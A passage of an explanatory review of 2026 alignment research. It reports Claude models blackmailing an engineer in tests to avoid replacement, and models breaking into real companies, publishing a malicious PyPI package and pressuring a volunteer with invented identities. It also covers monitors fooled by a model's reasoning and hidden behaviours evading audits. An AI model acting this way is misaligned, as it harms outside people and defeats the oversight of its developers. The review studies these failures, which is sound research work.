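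Inoculation prompting can also leave a trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler examples with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that instruction, but did so almost every time when it was present. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had this effect. In further experiments, such triggers were generally weaker but still present when models learned from their own attempts or wrote out their reasoning, both of which Anthropic's models had done.

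### Stories about AI

If training selects among characters that a model already knows from text, the characters in that text matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found persona features in four open models, searched a million web documents for related texts, and got stories about villains and domination. Fictional AI systems are another source of characters. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training had encouraged that goal.

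In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and Claude Opus 4 sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's later explanation. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model didn't use tools or act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned AIs behave in such stories, most likely from science fiction. Anthropic was firmer in its statements to the press, and Euronews (2026) quoted it as believing that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil".

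Several experiments support part of this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the name Claude. Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs made it less likely to misbehave, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

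Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour worked better than training it on examples alone. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios like those used to test it. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant's answers in these examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

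None of this shows that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. Training on stories about good AI might help whatever the cause, just as correct health advice repaired a model damaged by insecure code. A direct test would compare models trained with and without the science fiction, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report one. They have better evidence for their broader claim that the model relied on expectations from its early training where its safety training had gaps. As for the remedy, Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on these tests, though the researchers warn that other scenarios might lead to harmful actions.

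### Model size

Larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment in some studies but not in others. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 models were consistently affected, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

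Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets, most of them not about code. They measured how often each model showed eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, outside the subject of its training. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, is half of the possible increase, so Δ is 0.5.

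| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |

How much a model changed was not clearly related to its size, and the two newest models changed least. Qwen3.8's score may be due to its unusual design, which let the fine-tuning method adjust attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral 3 also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its high score.

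The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All the models in the table have 200 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show whether the effect becomes consistent in larger ones. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions at an average rate of 0.00, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the code rarely affects smaller models. Bad advice affects them much more. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

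A related effect does grow with model size. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on their own outputs. The models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the increase was larger in each bigger model, partly because the smaller models had complied more to begin with.

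### A shared character or the easiest solution

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that narrow training strengthens a character the model already represents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by finding the relevant directions in the model before any narrow training, which makes them less likely to be only a by-product of the misbehaviour.

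The main alternative explanation is that a model may learn to behave badly everywhere because that rule is easier for training to find than a narrower one, much as "go right" was easier than "reach the coin". To write insecure code and remain helpful elsewhere, a model has to learn both a harmful behaviour and the condition for using it. Behaving badly everywhere needs no condition, and it fits the training data equally well if all the examples are insecure code.

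In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea of a single evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After training, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data, for example by turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice, reduced misalignment by about half.

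The direction for misalignment also depends on the training data. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions learned from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. This is good evidence against a single direction shared by all such models. The correlation with distance is less decisive because it uses the best layer for each model and averages over groups of questions, both of which make it look stronger. A harmful character that appears mainly in familiar contexts would also produce this correlation.

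Domingues and colleagues' results also fit better with narrow training producing several characters than with it producing only one. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in the shift for at least one kind of bad behaviour. The persona model is compatible with this, but *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be or whether that character explains everything the fine-tuned model does.

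Narrow training might instead erode the good behaviour that developers added earlier, as the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion of safety training can't explain their result.

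Schreiber and Goldstein blame the broad change in behaviour on training that goes on too long. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions became measurably worse. Across the affected runs, stopping early preserved 93 per cent of the task learning on average. This supports the view that models can learn the task without the broad change, but they may already have changed internally by then. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data, the toxic persona feature was already stronger when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers.

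The explanations based on character and on ease of learning may both be right. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) argues, from experiments on Qwen2.5 models, that training strengthens an existing character when this is the easiest way to reduce the loss. Training on insecure code moved the models towards the misaligned character when it used low-rank fine-tuning, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same data moved them away from it, apparently because the model then had enough capacity to learn the coding habit separately. Schreiber and Goldstein used low-rank fine-tuning, as did Domingues and colleagues, so their rates may not apply to models whose developers train every weight.

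## When a model misjudges its own situation

Anthropic attributed Claude Opus 4's blackmail to the model mistaking a test for the opening of a dramatic story. In 2026, other Claude models reached the internet during security exercises, mistook the real systems they found there for part of the exercise, and attacked companies that had nothing to do with it.

A practice network and the real internet can look much the same to a model, but an attack on the real internet harms real people. To work out why a model made such an attack, it helps to distinguish its stated belief from its operative belief. The stated belief is what the model writes about its situation, either in its reasoning or in answer to a question. The operative belief is the one its actions depend on. Suppose a model writes that a network is simulated and attacks it. If the model stops once it has good evidence that the network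 is real, its stated belief was also operative. If it continues despite that evidence, the stated belief had little effect on its decision.

### Three attacks on real companies

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines three incidents in depth. In each, a model had to complete a capture-the-flag challenge, which means breaking into a practice network to retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

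Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run failing to break into the practice target, then found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In four separate runs, the model mistook the same company for its target.

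An internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down the machine it was attacking. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet and that neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants. It broke into one company's systems, but later recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

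Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and therefore wrong, but it then decided that it was probably on a simulated internet. When the outside systems installed its package, it assumed they were a scripted part of the exercise.

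### The claim that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to the report, the false statement in the prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

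On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, saying it should not have drawn so strong a conclusion from their written reasoning alone. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the faulty set-up. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models had already raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

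### Editing the evidence

Anthropic's researchers used resampling to test whether a model's stated belief influenced its actions. They cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. If an action depends on the belief that a target is simulated, strong evidence that the target is real should make the action less common.

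The table shows how often the models continued the attack. The researchers measured this differently for each model, so the figures are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Edit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was real | 0% by the original route |
| Internal model | None | 94.5% |
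| Internal model | Details that made the company look fictional | 100% |
| Internal model | Reasoning that began by stating that the company was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the user forbidding access | 0% |

The researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript just before the model committed itself to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before.

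The model did stop when a line in the output described the host as live on the public internet and "not a range replica", although in 22 per cent of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. So whether the target was real had some effect on the model's behaviour. But the line also implied that the host was outside the exercise, so the model may have stopped because the target was out of bounds rather than because the harm would be real.

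Reminders of the limits worked only briefly. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. The other two models showed the same pattern. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

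The internal model's belief came closer to guiding its actions, since it always stopped when its reasoning started from the statement that the company was real. Without that statement, when it was rerun from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the good behaviour that had encouraged Anthropic in July may have been luck.

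Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It acted on the belief that it had permission to access the system. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model already accepted this. When asked during the attack, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it said every time that it had no permission, but it raised the question itself in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

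Resampling has its own weakness. The model continues from a transcript that already contains hours of its attempts to break in, so it may persist partly because it is continuing a pattern. This matters less when comparing an edited transcript with an unedited one, since both contain the same attempts.

### Judging the same evidence without the context

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions and called it simulated in 72 per cent. It didn't address the question in the rest. In the period when the internal model was actively weighing the question, it had described the evidence as real in 31 per cent of its actions,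 while fresh copies judged 66 per cent of the outputs from that period to be real.

Some of this difference may be justified. The prompt's statement that there was no internet access was a good reason to doubt that any system was real, and the fresh copies didn't have it. Suppose this statement made the odds 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new sign of a real system was twice as likely on the real internet as in a replica. One sign would change the odds only to 99 to 2, so it would be right to keep thinking the system was simulated. After seven independent signs, the odds would be 99 to 128, and the system would more likely be real. Such signs are not fully independent, because a careful replica would reproduce many of them at once, but they should still move the estimate towards "real".

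Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as it continued the task. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. It acknowledged the possibility about 88 per cent of the time shortly after committing to publish the package, about 15 per cent by action 250, and near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. A false statement in the prompt can explain why the model started with the wrong belief, but not why it became more certain as the evidence against that belief grew.

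The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers and in 27 per cent of those it was promised would stay private. In one exchange it put the chance that the target of its attack was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. Among the cases where it had admitted some risk, the same challenge led it to insist in 56 per cent that everything was simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. Even an honest estimate of 5 per cent would not have justified the attack, just as a demolition crew shouldn't blow up a building that has a 5 per cent chance of being occupied.

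The internal model's answers were more candid. When the researchers suggested that it had been biased, it agreed at least partly in every answer, and in 28 per cent it switched to concluding that the internet was real.

### What the activations added

If Mythos 5 had represented the internet as real while writing that the internet was simulated, its activations might have shown the discrepancy. Anthropic examined them with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

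The model explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's descriptions referred to something as real, although the surrounding text didn't. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the description mentioned a real one. Under the template lens, words such as "probably" were active slightly more often when the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6 per cent of positions) than in matched text (8.2 per cent).

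Anthropic says these results are inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggest hidden doubt. An autoencoder can invent details, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. It would help to know how often the autoencoder gives the same descriptions when a model really is in a simulation.

Descriptions of the model's motives are even harder to interpret. In 4 per cent of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases might reveal a motive, or they might only describe the text, since the model was writing a justification. The evidence for biased reasoning therefore comes mainly from the model's behaviour and answers.

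### Repeating the situation in a simulation

Three incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of runs, by far the highest rate of the five models compared here. The rate was 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. It was lower for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, at 21 and 22 per cent, so newer models did not steadily improve on older ones.

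In about three quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but described the people it dealt with as bots or actors. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

That statement was correct, so the results are hard to apply to the real world. A model that harms only simulated people because it has noticed that they are simulated may be harmless elsewhere, or it may mistake real people for simulated ones. The absolute rates are probably also too high, because the program running the exercise was designed to provoke misbehaviour.

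### A test with the internet deliberately switched on

A case at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that this kind of failure can happen even when a model hasn't been told something false about its internet access. In July 2026, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

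Here the model relied mainly on deceiving people, as The Record noted, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents had exploited technical weaknesses. AISI's set-up also contributed in some runs, where a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the limits of the task. In others, the model went beyond those limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

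AISI initially said it couldn't be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments with simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 stood out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

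Outside scrutiny of Anthropic's own incidents is incomplete. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, but METR had apparently published no findings from this investigation by early December. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an earlier Anthropic report for METR, but relied on that report alone.

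### Error, bias or indifference

These incidents have three competing explanations, each with a different remedy. One is honest error, in which the model acts reasonably on wrong information and the remedy is to give it better information. Testers can seal the network, check that the task is solvable and state which systems are in scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends that they write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated. Honest error fits Opus 4.7 best, since clear notices changed its behaviour, although it was careless not to ask about permission.

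A model whose reasoning is biased towards finishing its task can explain away better information, so a way out of the task may help more. When the researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Once it had started to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of reruns. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command to do so didn't work, and the model went on to break into an outsider's computer.

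Training may have encouraged this bias. Many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, so "this is a simulation" was usually a correct guess there. A model that falls back on this guess whenever it is unsure would be misgeneralising, because the rule fits its training but fails on the real internet. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings weren't real. But such episodes became less common during training, so the rewards don't seem to have reinforced the habit. Anthropic found no single cause.

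Anthropic found that further training can reduce the bias. Some training tasks reward a model for respecting a legitimate obstacle and accepting failure. Anthropic left some early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, and now considers that a mistake. A version trained on a wider range of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

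Biased reasoning also creates a problem for anyone who relies on a model's account of its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors is a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. When the transcripts included Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

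If a model is indifferent to whether its target is real, correcting its belief won't change what it does. Developers then have to change what the model is willing to do, or block the action whatever the model believes. Mythos 5 showed some signs of indifference. Five times, it responded to evidence that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. A real server and a perfect copy are equivalent for finding the flag, much as two street corners with the same exits were equivalent for the Manhattan model's next move. However, Mythos 5 made none of these five remarks while considering a harmful action, and it did stop when told plainly that the host was real.

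The evidence on Mythos 5 fits a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness better than it fits honest error or complete indifference. The model's behaviour changed when it was certain, but it treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue. AISI found that it attacked even when it said real people would be harmed, which suggests more indifference. However, that result comes from simulations and depends on the model's answers to direct questions, and in Anthropic's tests such answers changed with the wording. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that it is in a simulation.

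## Detecting and correcting a mistaken representation

Anthropic audits its models before releasing them. In January 2026, it reported that these audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. But in September, it acknowledged that the audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the attacks on real companies. It has since added a test that resembles those incidents, a misconfigured security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits.

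If an audit finds nothing, either the model is sound or the auditors missed a fault. Researchers estimate how much audits miss by planting faults in models and having other people, or AI agents, look for them.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams looked for this hidden objective. The three that could study the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

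In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise on enough models to measure success rates. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

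| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, from prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model completes answers whose opening words a helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of standard safety tests | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

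The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. They didn't help when the agent had to write the prompts itself. Tools that read or edit activations helped with only some of the models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession. Tools that helped with easier models often made the agent do worse on harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool revealed good evidence, the agent could overlook it or draw the wrong conclusion.

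These rates don't measure false alarms, because every model had a flaw and an investigation counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. They also vary with how the researchers planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, but it was little or no help on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. An accidental flaw usually has no documents describing it, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to finding one, although a more capable investigator than Haiku might improve on them.

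*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) returned to the model that exploited reward-model biases. An AI agent that could chat with the model and read descriptions of its activations identified the root cause of its behavior without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

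### Comparing a model before and after training

Developers can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which is how OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues ran unrelated text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. This trace of the fine-tuning became much weaker when they mixed ordinary text into the data, so flaws planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than flaws from a developer's normal training. Shone and Dunlap compared models neuron by neuron, which also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

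*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to four versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, made the answer begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the lens's top ten. These words almost never appeared in the clean version. They were common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, more common after it was rewarded for cheating, and somewhat less common after safety training. The lens showed no sign of the flaw in any version on requests unrelated to code.

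The lens also worked on the model that exploited reward-model biases. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 on every kind of prompt, including simple arithmetic, and never appeared in a clean version of the model. But the researchers already knew the flaw and chose the words to match it. An auditor who didn't know the flaw would have to pick out "reward" from a list made up mostly of words like "chat" and "assistant".

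A model may also pass an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71 per cent of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It refused in the other 93 per cent, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

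Examining a model's activations can sometimes help trace a mistake to a fault in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian to a distressed message written in English. The message mentioned vodka, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the descriptions of activations from before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples.

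The J-lens showed no Russian words before "vodka" in the same transcript. In a wider test, an AI agent judged 18 claims about six transcripts. It did about as well with the lens as with the descriptions on four transcripts, but clearly worse on the other two. The correct answers came from the study that introduced the descriptions, which gave the descriptions an advantage. However, the experiment with champagne independently supports the Russian answer.

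### Monitoring a model in use

An audit can't cover every situation a model will meet, so developers also monitor models in use. Monitoring only what a model writes may not be enough. Anthropic's transcript monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives another reason to monitor activations as well. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

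Probes need the least compute of any monitor, because they use activations that the model computes anyway. In January 2026 Anthropic described *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a system that includes probes. Classifiers that need little compute screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic and used about a fortieth as much compute as the classifier it was compared with. Google DeepMind, which uses probes on Gemini, found that existing probe designs had trouble with texts longer than those in their training data.

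Both systems look for users trying to misuse the model, and people can label examples of attempted misuse more easily than examples of a model's mistaken belief about its situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one such belief, that the model is being tested. They read descriptions of activations at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description expressed this belief.

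The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, which suggests a false alarm rate of approximately 4 per cent. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the descriptions had picked up the subject being discussed. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from below 1 to about 14 per cent. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts, and in seven of those 10 sets the model never wrote that it was being tested. On the blackmail test, however, the method found the belief less often than reading the model's answers did, partly because 50 positions cover little of a long answer.

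A false-alarm rate of 4 per cent would be far too high for a monitor used on its own. If 100 of a million conversations involved a serious problem and the monitor caught them all, it would also flag about 40,000 harmless conversations, so only one alarm in 400 would be real. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, there would be about 500 false alarms, and one alarm in six would be real.

Descriptions can also get details wrong, such as by naming a king whom a text about a Korean dynasty didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several positions were also more often right. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness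 and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

This practical use reflects a change in priorities at Anthropic, whose interpretability team previously focused on explaining networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If developers then train a model against its monitor, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better.

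### Persona vectors

Better training data or inputs can prevent an error from forming, as experiments with the Manhattan and orbit models showed. But retraining a large model is expensive. If a developer knows which representation causes the error, it may be cheaper to change that representation directly, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender in hiring.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a similar method for character traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. A language model takes a description of the trait and writes prompts that encourage it and prompts that discourage it. The persona vector, v, is the mean activation with the trait minus the mean activation without it.

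To suppress the trait in a trained model, the developer subtracts a multiple of v from each activation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as a counterpart to shaping character with examples, since it needs no retraining. It also cites later work in which researchers added together vectors for several personality traits.

Counterintuitively, adding the vector during training can also keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose a dataset would move the model's activations from 0 to 4 along v, the vector for malice. If the developer adds 4v to the activations throughout training, the model can fit the data without changing its weights in that direction. When the developer stops adding 4v after training, the activations return to about 0. Inoculation prompting works similarly, by asking the model for the bad behaviour during training.

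Chen and colleagues tested both uses on open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but also tended to lower the models' general ability. Adding it during training limited the trait with less loss of ability. How far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards, so developers can also compare a model's position along the vector before and after training to test for the trait. However, a developer has to think of the trait first, and few would have prepared a vector for a nineteenth-century character before training a model on old names for birds.

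### Editing a stored fact

Model editing aims at a narrower target, such as a single false fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues treated part of a layer as a table that maps a key to a value. The key k is the pattern that the layer receives at the end of a name, such as "Eiffel Tower", and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream in response. To make a model place the tower in Rome, they worked out a value v that leads to that answer and changed the layer's weights W. In its simplest form the change is

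W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new weights turn k into exactly v, but they also change the output for every other key that overlaps with k. If the keys for the Eiffel Tower and another landmark both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3, the other landmark's value shifts by 30 per cent of the change made for the Eiffel Tower. Superposition makes such overlaps common. Meng and colleagues adjusted the update to disturb frequent keys less, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

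An edit can also be too narrow. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and recommend a different train to visitors. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to make such related changes, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods. Peter Hase and colleagues found in the same year that knowing which layer a fact was located in hardly helped predict which layer was best to edit. In a 2024 study by Akshat Gupta and colleagues, models given many successive edits gradually forgot earlier ones and eventually lost much of their general ability.

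### Whether the representation changed

A model may give a corrected answer while its underlying representation stays the same. One test is to ask about consequences that weren't part of the correction, as Cohen and colleagues did. Another is to see how easily the old behaviour returns. In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues studied a model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples restored most of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide knowledge of cyberattacks instead of removing it.

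A third test removes whatever the correction added to the activations, to see whether the improvement disappears. The researchers who developed the J-lens tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections, not on how to act in the tasks.

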